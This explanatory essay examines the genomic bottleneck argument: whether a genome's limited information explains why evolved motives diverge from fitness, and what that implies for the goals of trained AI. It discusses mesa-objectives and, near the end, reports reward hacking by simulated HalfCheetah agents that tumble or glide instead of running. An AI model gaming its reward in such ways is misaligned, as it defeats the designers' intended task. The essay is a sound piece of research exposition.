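# The genomic information bottleneck: why evolution specifies learning machinery instead of goals

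## The argument from genome size to learned goals

Natural selection spreads inherited traits only because they help their bearers, or their bearers' relatives, to reproduce. Yet the people it produced want food, status, love and company, and almost nobody plans to raise the share of their own genes in the next generation. One proposed explanation is the *genomic bottleneck*, which refers to the fact that a genome, the complete DNA of an organism, carries far less information than a list of all the connections in a large brain would need. According to this explanation, the genome had no room to specify what people should want, so evolution supplied the means of learning, and people's goals form as they grow up.

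The gap between people's motives and reproduction is easiest to see where the two conflict. People use contraception, and a taste for sweetness that led their ancestors to scarce nutrition now makes many of them overweight. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses both cases to explain how a trained AI model could acquire an objective different from the one its training measured. Much of the vocabulary for discussing this risk comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which also gives the example of people deciding to have no children. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues offered the comparison with evolution as an illustration and did not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. The argument from genome size relies more heavily on the comparison, because it identifies one feature of evolution as the cause of the gap.

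### Genomes, brains and the two loops

The human genome is a string of about three billion positions, each holding one of four chemical letters. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Two such questions are enough to pick one letter out of four, so each position holds at most two bits. An object's *description length* is the number of bits in its shortest specification, which can be small even when the object is very large. The neuroscientist Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, gives the example of a grid-shaped nervous system in which each neuron (nerve cell) connects to its four nearest neighbours. That single rule specifies the whole grid, whatever its size. Real brains are much less regular, and a plain list of the connections in a human brain would take up several hundred thousand times as much space as the genome.

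Development is the process that turns a fertilized egg into a body with a brain. Cells divide and specialize, neurons send out fibres that follow chemical cues, and connections form, persist or disappear. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of what neuroscience might offer AI safety, compares this to uncompressing a file, with the genome holding wiring rules and development producing the wiring. Development also depends on the environment. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) describes inherited developmental programs that take the conditions an individual meets as their input. The individual receives its genes at conception, so nothing it meets afterwards can have influenced the selection that shaped them. Innate traits here are those that appear without learning from experience. They can appear years after birth, as the changes of puberty do, and the genome need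 not contain every detail of them.

*Fitness* here means inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on copies of one's genes, including through relatives, who carry many of the same genes. *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990) repeats the biologist Grafen's point that Darwinian fitness is not the number of offspring an individual happens to produce. If one identical twin has five children and the other dies young in an accident, their inherited design is still equally fit, because selection acts on a design's average effects over many bearers and generations.

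Two processes therefore shape a brain, and Zador calls them the outer and inner loops. In the outer loop, selection changes which genes are common from one generation to the next. In the inner loop, experience changes the connections in one brain during one life. Zador treats evolution as a kind of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), with the number of offspring as the reward. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, an essay against using evolution to forecast the course of AI, assumes a deliberately low rate of two updates per second for the brain. At that rate, the inner loop makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while selection shifts the population's genes once, and slightly. Death then erases what the inner loop has learned, except what people have passed on through culture. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* similarly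 describes an outer loop that is slow and needs a great deal of data but is driven directly by death and reproduction, and an inner loop that is fast but may go wrong.

### What "goal" can mean

Suppose a girl grows up eating her grandmother's rice pudding and comes to love it. She learns to cook it, and at forty she will drive across a city for a version that tastes right. A question about the "goal" of this behaviour can be about evolutionary history, her brain's reward system, or what she herself wants.

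Her ancestors whose appetites drew them to energy-rich food survived and reproduced somewhat more often, so the genes behind those appetites spread. None of these ancestors needed to have fitness in mind, and phrases such as "evolution's goal" are shorthand for this history of births and deaths.

A *reward signal* is an inherited internal signal that strengthens or weakens whatever led to it. Hers responds to sweetness, among other things, because of how her brain is built now. Sweetness is a *proxy*, a detectable cue that tracked fitness in ancestral conditions, when sweet things were usually nourishing.

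She wants pudding made from this recipe, with cardamom, preferably at her grandmother's table. This is a *learned goal*, something she came to want through experience. *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives a similar example, in which evolution supplied the author's hunger and the author worked out that a trip to the fridge would provide a slice of Swiss cheese.

Each of these can vary without the others. An artificial sweetener tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy, so it triggers the reward without the benefit that selection once favoured. The girl may also go on wanting the old recipe after her palate has changed and other desserts would please her more, in which case the learned goal has outlasted the reward that shaped it. Hubinger and colleagues use two terms. The *base objective* is the criterion the outer process uses to optimize a system, and the *mesa-objective* is the criterion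 the resulting system optimizes for. Fitness is clearly the base objective in the girl's case, but either sweetness or the pudding could be called the mesa-objective. The argument from genome size needs to distinguish sweetness from the pudding, since it attributes the taste for sweetness to the genes and the love of the pudding to experience.

To explain why an organism's motives differ from what selection favored, evolutionary psychologists distinguish executing adaptations from maximizing fitness. An adaptation is an inherited mechanism that spread because it solved a recurring problem better than the alternatives around at the time. A fitness maximizer would work out, in each new situation, which action leaves the most copies of its genes, whereas an adaptation executer runs its inherited mechanisms whether or not they still have that effect. Tooby and Cosmides illustrate this with Israeli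 kibbutzim, which raised unrelated children together in small groups from infancy. Those children later lacked sexual interest in one another, although they were suitable partners. On Tooby and Cosmides's account, an inherited mechanism treats early closeness as a sign of kinship and reduces attraction, and in the kibbutzim that sign was misleading. Asking how the avoidance raised the children's fitness would miss this explanation. They trace that mistake to a habit of speaking about evolution as though it had purposes, and then attributing the same purposes to organisms.

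### The six premises

Several explanations of why motives and fitness differ are compatible with all of this, and the argument from genome size is one of them. Its steps come from neuroscience, evolutionary psychology and machine learning, and people who defend one step do not always accept the others.

1. A genome holds far less information than a full list of a large brain's connections.
2. A genome therefore cannot encode detailed behaviour.
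3. Evolution therefore encodes learning machinery: the brain's layout, rules for changing connections, biases of attention, and reward signals.
4. Goals therefore form during life, and genes cannot specify them directly.
5. This limit on what genes can specify, and not selection as such, separates human motives from fitness.
6. Gradient descent, the standard method of training artificial neural networks, writes straight to the network's weights, and so escapes the limit.

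The comparison in Premise 1 takes only multiplication and division, but the measured numbers of DNA letters, neurons and connections it uses are uncertain.

The step from storage to behaviour in premise 2 is empirical. It holds only if detailed behaviour needs more wiring detail than short rules can supply. The grid of neurons shows that counting bits cannot settle this, so the evidence has to come from what animals do without learning. Zador's calculation supports premise 1, but he concludes that most animal behaviour is innate and that the genome carries it in compressed form. If premise 2 is right, the girl's genome could hold neither an instruction to seek out rice pudding nor a complete routine for finding and preparing food.

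Premise 3 is also empirical, since it concerns what selection produced. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) infers it directly from the genome's limited storage. Specifying the brain's connections would take orders of magnitude more information than the genome can hold, so the genome specifies a process of development that builds a brain able to learn. Accounts of the genomic bottleneck differ over how much is in place before learning. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) describes evolution and development as producing largely functional modules that experience only has to fine-tune or connect. Zador similarly describes circuits for perceiving faces as an inherited scaffold on which each person learns particular faces. The argument about goals assumes that less is inherited. The girl gets a palate, a reward signal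 that responds to sweetness, a rule that strengthens whatever came before the signal, and perhaps a readiness to attend to the people who feed her.

Premise 4 contains two claims. The first, that goals form during life, is empirical and hard to doubt in the girl's case, because in another family she would have loved another dish. The second, that genes cannot specify such goals directly, is about mechanism. Her brain builds the concept of rice pudding only after birth, so it is unclear what an inherited reward circuit could attach to.

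Premise 5 is about which of the facts in premises 1 to 4 is responsible for the gap, so two people could agree on all of those facts and still disagree about it. It also implies that, with a much larger genome, selection could have produced people who pursue fitness itself. Much of the reasoning comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who describe DNA as an "information funnel." Early humans could not learn from their senses that DNA existed, or how their actions affected their genetic fitness. To care directly about fitness, they would have needed an innate model of both, and its long description would have had to pass through that funnel. A model of food or pain can be short because it relates directly to what the senses detect.

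The same authors name a second cause, unrelated to storage. Inferring from scratch which actions serve fitness takes more computation than following ready-made proxies. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* attributes the gap to the two-level arrangement, in which an outer process builds a learner and the learner then trains on its own signals. On that view, a larger genome would not necessarily have closed the gap if evolution had kept the two levels. So even with the phrase "not selection as such", premise 5 competes with other explanations held by people who agree that evolution and AI training differ.

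Premise 6 combines a fact about gradient descent with an explanatory inference. A neural network's *weights* are adjustable numbers, comparable to connection strengths in a brain. Gradient descent measures the network's error on some examples, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce that error, adjusts every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats. It changes the weights directly rather than through a compact code, which is why Hubinger and colleagues hold that current deep learning has no information funnel. Zador draws a similar contrast within biology, where learning can change connections directly but evolution can change them only through the genome.

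This suggests that a training objective can shape a network's goals in a way that fitness could never shape the girl's. It is as if a process adjusted every connection in her brain after each meal, according to a score for what she had eaten. How well this comparison holds depends partly on which biological process training resembles. Zador thinks training has to do the work of both loops at once, and suggests that "supervised evolution" would perhaps be as accurate a name as "supervised learning".

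## How much a genome can hold and how much a brain's wiring needs

Premise 1 compares two amounts of information, which Zador estimates from round numbers. The human genome has three billion positions at two bits each, so it can hold at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador rounds this up to about one gigabyte, or roughly an hour of streaming video.

Zador assumes the brain has 100 billion (10¹¹) neurons with at least a thousand connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in total. These could be stored in a directory with one entry per neuron, listing the numbers of the neurons it connects to. The position of an entry shows where its connections start, so only their ends take up space. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes 37 yes-or-no questions, or 37 bits, because each answer halves the candidates and 2³⁷ is the first power of two above 10¹¹. The directory therefore needs 37 × 10¹⁴,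 or 3.7 × 10¹⁵, bits. That is about 460 terabytes, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. He gives the gap as at least six orders of magnitude (factors of ten), though his figures put it slightly below that.

The directory records whether two neurons connect but not how strongly. Zador expects a few extra bits per connection to cover strength, since synapses, the junctions between neurons, are noisy and may not hold a precise value. Three more bits per connection would make the directory 8 percent larger. The order of the targets within an entry carries no information, so leaving it out would save about eight and a half bits per connection for a neuron with a thousand targets. Neither change would alter the gap between what the genome can hold and what the wiring needs by as much as a factor of two.

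The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. Naming one of 302 neurons takes nine bits, so a list of the worm's connections needs about 63,000 bits. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, reach a similar figure of about 90,000 bits by using a grid with a row and a column for every neuron and a one or a zero in each square. The worm's genome has about 100 million positions and can hold 200 million bits, over two thousand times as much as either estimate. It therefore has room for a complete list, although this does not show that it contains one.

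A human genome is about thirty times as long as the worm's, but a list of the human brain's connections would be almost sixty billion times as long as the worm's list. If the whole human genome encoded wiring, it could list the connections of about 330,000 neurons with a thousand connections each. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that the human cortex alone, the brain's folded outer layer, has about ten billion neurons and that specifying its wiring would take at least 10¹⁵ bits.

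### How much of the genome counts

Six billion bits is an upper limit that generously assumes every DNA letter matters and none repeats information found elsewhere. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* puts the protein-coding share of the genome at barely 2 percent. Some of the rest regulates when and where cells use genes, but how much is still disputed.

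One way to estimate the working share is to look for positions where natural selection has detectably preserved or favoured particular letters. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, cite a figure of less than 15 percent for humans. Fifteen percent of the ceiling is 900 million bits, which widens the gap between genome and directory from 600,000-fold to about four million-fold. The positions under selection probably also hold less than two bits each, because different sequences can often do the same job. However, Hledík and colleagues argue that regions without detectable selection could still hold a good deal of information, if selection slightly favours certain letters at a very large number of positions. The 15 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to the total.

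Repetition also reduces a genome's information content. Virus-like sequences called transposable elements have copied themselves throughout human chromosomes. An element of 300 letters takes 600 bits to write out, but an identical second copy needs only a reference to the first, with about 32 bits for its location and nine for its length. Some copies have since changed or taken on functions, but a genome with long repeated passages still has a description length well below two bits per letter.

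The genome also has to specify a liver, a skeleton and an immune system, so not all of it can be devoted to the brain. But the other organs' share can't simply be subtracted. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) point out in *The Genomic Code* that embryos reuse the same proteins in different places and combinations, so extensively that particular proteins can't be tied to particular tissues. A gene that helps to shape the gut can also be used in the brain without any extra DNA, apart from whatever sequence switches it on there.

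All of these corrections lower the genome's side of the comparison, so Zador's figure understates the gap between the genome and the directory.

### What the directory measures

The directory is the same length whether or not the connections follow a pattern. For a grid of 10¹¹ neurons with four connections each, it would take about 1.5 × 10¹³ bits, although a single rule describes the whole grid. The figure of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits applies to an *arbitrary* wiring diagram, in which knowing some of the connections doesn't help predict the others.

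Six billion bits can distinguish at most 2 to the power of six billion cases. The number of possible wiring diagrams is far larger, so genomes of that size can specify only a tiny fraction of them, however development decodes the DNA. That leaves open whether genomes can specify the diagrams animals need. No general method exists for finding the shortest description of an object, so the length of the shortest description of a human brain's wiring is unknown, and the directory gives only an upper bound. An adult's connections also store what the person has learned, which the genome does not have to supply.

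Shuvaev and colleagues describe several kinds of short rule that could do much of the wiring. In one, growing nerve fibres find their targets by the molecules on the surfaces of other cells. If each neuron either has or lacks each of ten such molecules, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds of neuron, and a table showing which kinds connect to which has about a million entries. At one bit per entry, the table uses less than a five-thousandth of the genome's capacity, and it can wire a brain of any size. But it doesn't distinguish between neurons of the same kind, so position, chance or experience decides which of them connect. The cortex also repeats similar columns of cells, so one description can apply in many places, and some patterns in the visual cortex can organize themselves through simple rules that depend on activity.

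Such rules easily produce repeated modules. Shuvaev and colleagues doubt that these modules can hold more specialized knowledge, such as a rat's inborn fear of the smell of foxes. Their experiments on compressing artificial networks address that question. The count alone cannot settle it, because the answer depends on how much irregular detail a behaviour requires.

### Whether a longer genome would help

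The human genome is about average in size for a mammal, and Zador notes that the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as long. He concludes that the human genome could have been much larger, so its limited capacity might be "a feature rather than a bug". On this view, a short genome favours general wiring rules over detailed ones that suit only past conditions.

The lungfish shows that genome size is not a fixed constraint, but even a genome 40 times the length of ours would be far too small to list every connection in the human brain. It could hold 240 billion bits, and the list would be about 15,000 times larger. Storing it would take a genome as long as 600,000 human ones. Duplicated or random sequence makes a genome longer without adding anything that fits the organism to its surroundings. That useful content comes from selection, which has limits of its own.

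The geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated how fast selection can add information to a genome. He calculated that a variant that starts at frequency *p* in a population and spreads to everyone adds log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a variant initially carried by one individual in 1,024 would add ten bits. For the variant to spread, carriers of the old version must leave fewer descendants. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) connects this with J. B. S. Haldane's earlier finding that the number of deaths needed to replace one variant with another does not depend on how strong the selection is. Kimura's contribution was to equate this number with the information gained.

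*Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (Kimura, 1960) gives the rate at which selection adds information to the genome as 1.44 times the *substitutional load*, the loss of average fitness while better variants replace worse ones. Kimura estimated the load at 0.199, so selection adds about 0.29 bits per generation. At roughly one generation a year, this adds up to about 10⁸ bits over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, when many animal groups first appear in the fossil record. That is about a sixtieth of the human genome's capacity. He repeated the estimate in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961).

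*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) disputes Kimura's unit, arguing that selection between two variants has only two possible outcomes and so can never create more than one bit. By this measure, the rare variant in the example above adds one bit instead of ten.

The physicist David MacKay later challenged this speed limit in the chapter "Why have sex?" of his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). He concluded that a population relying on mutation alone gains at most about one bit per generation. Sexual reproduction raises this to the order of √G bits, where G is the size of the genome, because it shuffles the parents' variants. If G positions can each hold a good or a bad letter, the number of good letters varies among the offspring by about √G, and keeping the better half raises the average by a similar amount. For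 100 million positions, √G is 10,000. MacKay's model assumes that every good letter adds to fitness independently of the others, whereas real genes interact.

Hledík and colleagues derive a more general bound. They define information by comparing evolution under selection with evolution by chance alone. If selection fixes the letters at 100 positions, replaying the history would give the same letters there each time, which amounts to 200 bits. At the remaining positions the letters would probably differ from one replay to the next, so they hold none. When selection only makes some outcomes likelier than others, it adds a fraction of a bit at each position. The amount gained in one generation is then at most

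*k* × *N* × *C*,

where *N* is the size of the population and *C* is a measure, in bits, of how much the chances of reproducing vary between genotypes. The factor *k* is 2 when selection acts on both parents and 1 in asexual reproduction.

Their example assumes an effective population of 10,000, meaning that chance has as much influence as it would in an idealized population of that size. With *k* = 2 and a modest *C* of 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation, or 6 × 10⁸ bits over a million generations, a tenth of the genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues think selection is unlikely to have reached this total, since some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have undone earlier gains.

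The bound is about 2,000 times Kimura's rate because weak selection can gain more information per unit of selection than strong selection can. Suppose only carriers of a new variant reproduce, so that it takes over in one generation. The amount of selection, measured in bits, then equals the information gained, which is the sort of case Kimura's calculation describes. But a new variant in a finite population eventually spreads to everyone or disappears, even without selection. Weak selection only has to shift those odds, so it can gain up to *N* bits per unit of selection.

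Even at the faster rate of 600 bits per generation, selection would need about six trillion generations to specify the human directory. The bound grows with population size, but a population a thousand times larger would still need six billion generations. Life has existed for only about four billion years, so a larger genome would not have made an explicit list possible for an animal with a brain like ours and a generation of a year or longer.

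### Keeping information against mutation

Selection also has to preserve the information it has accumulated, because copying errors constantly degrade it. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, starts from an error rate in mammals of about 10⁻⁸ per position per generation. At that rate, copying 100 million positions produces one error on average. If removing each harmful error requires one death, selection can protect only about 100 million positions, or 25 megabytes at two bits each. The essay concludes that animals reached this limit long ago and have since exchanged old complexity for new. Yudkowsky later added that simulations did not match this result.

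*Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains why sexual reproduction relaxes the limit. When individuals carry a large average number *M* of harmful mutations, shuffling genes makes this number vary by about √*M* between them. Removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about √*M*, so one death can eliminate many mutations. The amount of information selection can maintain then scales with the inverse square of the mutation rate instead of the inverse. At an error rate of 10⁻⁸, this simple formula gives roughly 10¹⁶ positions, far more than any genome contains.

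Hledík and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 independently inherited positions, each with a good and a bad variant. Selection was so weak that each position stored only about 0.09 bits, but together the positions stored 88 bits, and maintaining them required very little inequality in reproduction. Simulated populations without genetic shuffling kept less information for the same inequality. The researchers infer that in typical populations the size of the genome, or some other factor, limits information more than the unequal reproduction needed to maintain it. But they note that information is harder to maintain than in their simplest cases when genes interact, or when positions close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together.

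Shadrin and Parkhomchuk (2014), in *Drake's rule as a consequence of approaching channel capacity*, take the opposite view. They note that related species have roughly the same number of functional mutations per genome in each generation, even when their genomes differ greatly in size. Their formal model would explain this if every genome stored nearly as much information as its mutation rate allows. In that case, a lineage could add useful information only by copying its DNA more accurately. The dispute affects how much of its capacity a genome can use, but it doesn't affect premise 1, because even a full human genome would hold far less information than the directory needs.

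### The dispute over too few genes

Before bit counts became familiar, people made a similar argument from the number of genes. The biologist Paul Ehrlich argued that the human genome, then thought to contain about 30,000 genes, had too few to account for the brain's complexity, so genes could not matter much in forming the mind. In *Genes and Cultures*, Ehrlich and Feldman (2003) attack the wider idea that natural selection has programmed much or most human behaviour into the genome, and call evolutionary psychology a series of "just-so" stories. The psychologist Gary Marcus answered the "gene shortage" argument in *The Birth of the Mind* (2004).

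Part of Marcus's answer, in a short piece for Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002), is that genes work together. His example is pax-6, a gene whose protein acts as a signal to other genes, which signal to others in turn. About 2,500 genes end up helping to build an eye. People without pax-6 lack irises, and flies without it lack eyes. When the biologist Walter Gehring triggered the gene on a fly's antenna, an extra eye grew there. Triggering one gene can therefore start the construction of a whole organ, and building that organ in another place doesn't require another set of instructions.

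Counting genes is also misleading because genes can act in combination. If 37 genes could each be on or off independently, they would produce more than 10¹¹ patterns, enough to give every neuron in the human brain its own label. But wiring the brain also requires instructions for setting each gene correctly in each cell and for determining which labels connect, and those instructions must fit in the same six billion bits. The reply to Ehrlich therefore resolves the shortage of genes but not the shortage of bits.

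Ehrlich's inference also fails because a regular network can be described without listing every connection. A small number of genes rules out a separate gene for each connection, but it does not rule out extensive inherited structure. The estimated number of genes has since fallen by a third, to about 20,000, without changing either side's argument, which suggests that the gene count did not decide the matter.

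### Whether a genome is a blueprint

In the Los Angeles Times' *Genetics Will Help Social Engineers Nurture the Brain's Nature*, Marcus rejected the views of genes as blueprints and as dictators. If the genome is not a blueprint, comparing its length with a list of the brain's connections may be misleading, because the genome may be more like a recipe than a description of every connection.

The biology supports the premise of this objection. DNA doesn't correspond to the body part by part, as a blueprint does to a building. Proteins called transcription factors, usually working in groups, attach to DNA and help turn genes on or off. The same factor can activate a gene in one type of cell and suppress it in another. Many of these proteins gather at stretches of DNA called enhancers, and the human genome has hundreds of thousands of enhancers, perhaps millions. One enhancer may affect several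 genes, and one gene may respond to many enhancers, some of them millions of letters away. DNA folds in ways that bring distant stretches together, and the folding changes constantly. Quanta Magazine concludes from this that the genome is neither a blueprint nor an algorithm.

Mitchell and Cheney also criticize the usual alternatives. Calling the genome a program suggests explicit steps that run in order to a fixed result. A recipe is a closer comparison, because a baker relies on chemistry that is not written in the recipe, but the comparison explains little about mechanism. They think describing DNA as one resource among many, alongside the egg and the environment, is too vague to build a theory on.

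They propose that the genome contains a *generative model* of the organism. The idea comes from machine learning, where an *autoencoder* is a network with a narrow middle layer. Its encoder compresses an input, such as a picture of a horse, into a small set of numbers called latent variables. Its decoder expands them into a picture again, and training reduces the difference between the two pictures. In some versions, the decoder can also turn new values of these variables into pictures of horses that weren't in the training data.

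In the biological version, evolution does the compressing over many generations, and the DNA sequence holds the latent variables. The sequence directly specifies how strongly certain molecules stick to one another. Those attractions determine which genes are active in a cell, and so which proteins it makes and what kind of cell it becomes. Cells then divide, signal and move, and each new type of cell reads the same DNA differently, so an embryo builds its own decoder as it grows. In 1957 the biologist Conrad Waddington drew this process as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys, where each valley is a possible fate for the cell. Mitchell and Cheney adopt his picture of genes as pegs pulling on ropes beneath the landscape. Many pegs shape each valley and each peg affects many valleys, so no peg corresponds to a single feature of the animal.

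The model explains some facts that a blueprint model does not. Genetically identical animals raised in nearly identical conditions still differ in detail, because molecular noise affects each animal's development. One genome can also produce several forms, as in ants, where conditions during development help determine whether an egg becomes a worker, a soldier or a queen. But Mitchell and Cheney offer the model as a conceptual analogy. They do not estimate, in bits, how far the genome compresses an organism, and they list the "data format" of the genome's information as an open question.

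The objection does not remove the ceiling, because six billion bits can distinguish only so many cases under any code. Mitchell and Cheney themselves call the genome an information bottleneck that cannot specify the number, position and type of every cell. But the objection does change what the ceiling means, because the length of a description depends on what the system decoding it already supplies. In a growing embryo, protein folding, the stickiness of cells and the tension of membranes all follow from physics and chemistry, and DNA only has to channel them. The fertilized egg also contributes proteins and chemical marks on its DNA, although these largely depend on the parents' genomes. All of this lets a short sequence produce far more structure than its length suggests, though it does not amount to a stored list of connections.

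Many different wiring diagrams would serve an animal equally well, so the genome only has to make the unsuitable ones unlikely. The narrower the range of wiring that supports an inherited ability, the more information the genome needs to specify it. That range could be wide for an animal that learns most of its skills and much narrower for a spider that must build a web without practice.

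## What a small genome can still build in before birth

According to Premise 2, a genome too small to list a brain's connections is also too small to encode detailed behaviour. Zador, who named the genomic bottleneck, starts from the same numbers but concludes that animals inherit most of their behaviour through compressed rules for wiring a brain.

Zador's main argument is that animals develop many abilities too soon after birth to have learned them entirely from experience. He mentions an artificial system for answering questions about images that trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for almost four months to collect as many. Most animals have much less time than that. Squirrels jump from tree to tree within months of birth, colts walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Zador doubts that even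 a powerful, undiscovered method of learning from unlabelled experience would be fast enough. Some inborn responses are also very specific. Mice, for example, react defensively to a shape that looms overhead as a bird of prey would.

The argument is weaker for people, whom Zador calls outliers because they spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. He also thinks innate and learned behaviour usually work together. In rats, for example, neurons called place cells become active when the animal is in a particular spot, and together they form a map of its surroundings. Pups form such a map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but each map records a place the pup has visited.

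On this account, the genome contains wiring rules, not the behaviours themselves, so premise 2 depends on how much behaviour short rules can produce.

### Short rules for large networks

The single rule that wires a grid of neurons produces a more complex network if we give each neuron one of two colours and add one condition, that neurons connect only to neighbours of the opposite colour. In a developing brain, molecules on a cell's surface can serve as the colours.

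*Complex Computation from Developmental Priors* (Barabási and Beynon, 2021) shows how such molecules could build a simple visual system. A sheet of neurons might receive an image, with four genes each most active near a different corner of the sheet. A neuron in the next layer that accepts connections only from cells using the top-left gene will respond to the top-left corner of the image. If it accepts only cells using both the top-left and top-right genes, it will respond to the top centre, where the two overlap. If it accepts cells using either the top-left or the bottom-right gene, it will respond to a diagonal. Four genes and a few conditions can produce detectors for several regions and shapes, and the same rules work for a sheet of a thousand neurons or a million.

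Experiments on flies suggest that surface molecules can specify fine detail as well as rough layout. The fly gene Dscam can produce many versions of a protein that neurons use to recognize one another. When researchers reduced the number of versions, touch-sensitive neurons still grew into roughly the right area but no longer branched correctly or connected to the right partners.

A short description is useful only if development can carry it out. Zador gives the example of an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules. The instruction fits on one line, but following it takes a long search through possible networks, and an embryo cannot play the games needed to test them. The relevant length is therefore that of the shortest description a growing brain can turn into wiring.

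### Compressing a trained network

Shuvaev and colleagues used two artificial networks to test whether compact rules can produce a network that performs a particular task. A large "phenotype network", which stands for the brain, performs the task. A much smaller "genomic network", which stands for the genome, generates the large network's weights.

The genomic network takes two labels as input, one for each of two neurons in the large network, and outputs the strength of the connection between those neurons. It receives no data from the task itself. Each label is a string of ones and zeros, and each digit records whether the neuron carries a certain molecular tag. In the simplest experiment each label has ten digits, so the genomic network has 20 inputs. Running it once for every possible connection fills in all the weights of the large network.

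The artificial genome has to store only the adjustable numbers in the genomic network. The labels take up no space, because they only number the neurons or give their positions, and longer labels add few adjustable numbers. Labels for 10¹¹ neurons, the number Zador assumes for a human brain, would need 37 binary digits each, so the genomic network would have 74 inputs instead of 20. A compact genome can therefore assign a strength to every connection in a very large brain, but it can produce only the wiring patterns that a small network can express.

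Training repeats a cycle of three steps:

1. The researchers train the large network briefly on its task by gradient descent, starting in the first round from random weights.
2. They train the genomic network to reproduce the large network's new weights as closely as its small size allows.
3. They replace the large network's weights with the genomic network's approximation and start the next round from there.

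Over many rounds, the large network settles on weights that work well and that a small genomic network can also generate. Shuvaev and colleagues write the aim as minimizing

*J* = *E*₀(*G*) + *λH*(*G*),

where *G* is the artificial genome, *E*₀ is the large network's error before it has had any training with the weights it received, *H* is the complexity of the genome, and *λ* sets how much complexity counts against accuracy. They estimate *H* by counting the genomic network's adjustable numbers. In practice they fix that count in advance and then reduce the error as far as they can.

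They first used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and then CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour photographs in ten categories such as airplanes and cats. The table shows the share of new images the large network classified correctly straight after the genomic network generated its weights. A network with random weights gets about 10 percent right on either task.

| Task | Numbers in the large network | Numbers in the artificial genome | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary training |
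|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST | 636,010 | 1,353 | 470-fold | 91% | 98% |
| MNIST | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 9,378 | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

To test whether the arrangement of the weights mattered, the researchers shuffled the generated weights in the MNIST network. Its initial accuracy fell to chance, but it still learned much faster than a network with ordinary random weights, so some of the benefit came from having weights of suitable sizes.

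Part of the compression is possible because the large networks have more weights than they need. Engineers can often delete 90 percent of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy, so the skill of a network with 636,010 weights can be described with far fewer numbers. Deleting unnecessary connections would not be enough for a brain, because the human cortex is already sparsely connected and a list of its connections would still be far too long for the genome.

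Compression gave the CIFAR-10 networks a higher starting score but did not make them learn faster. They improved along the same curve as a network that started from random weights.

### Transfer to new tasks

An inherited circuit is more valuable if it also helps with situations that earlier generations did not face. Shuvaev and colleagues first tested for this benefit by training the compressed MNIST network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. The network learned somewhat more slowly than one with random weights, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. The researchers suspected that recognizing digits is too simple a task to teach a network anything general about images.

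The richer photographs gave a better result. The researchers retrained networks from CIFAR-10 to read house numbers in street photographs. A network that started with random weights needed about 20 passes through the training images. A network that started with all the weights of the CIFAR-10 network needed one pass, as did a network whose starting weights were generated by an artificial genome 92 times smaller.

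The benefit came from the early layers, which process simple image features. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 passes and the uncompressed version after 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights, because those layers had specialized in the categories of the photographs. The researchers see a parallel in animals, where neurons in the lower visual system respond in similar ways across species and later stages are more specialized.

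### Games and the simulated cheetah

The next tests used reinforcement learning instead of labelled examples. In the Atari game BeamRider, a network with about 3.3 million weights played almost as well before training as a fully trained one, even when the genomic network that set its initial weights was about 3,500 times smaller. The results for Space Invaders were similar. But training only doubled the BeamRider score of a network that started with random weights, so the genome may not have needed to store much skill.

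HalfCheetah is a simulated animal that earns reward for running forward and loses some for using force. Networks starting from random weights typically found odd ways to move, such as tumbling on the head or flipping over and gliding on the back, which often earned about as much reward as running. Researchers call this reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Networks with weights from a compressed genome ran normally from the first attempt, with scores already close to their eventual best, and none of them learned to tumble or flip.

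Shuvaev and colleagues then increased gravity by 50 percent. Both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered within several hundred attempts. The uncompressed ones improved much more slowly because they had to unlearn their tricks. The researchers conclude that compression acted as a *regularizer*, a constraint that makes a network less likely to fit peculiarities of its training conditions.

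This suggests that a small genome could affect how animals pursue a reward, as well as how much they know at birth. But the evidence is thin. The learning curves come from four training runs, and the compression was only 4.9-fold, far smaller than the gap between a human genome and a human brain. The result also depends on the normal gait being easier to compress than the tricks. If an exploit were simple and regular, a compact genome could pass it on just as easily.

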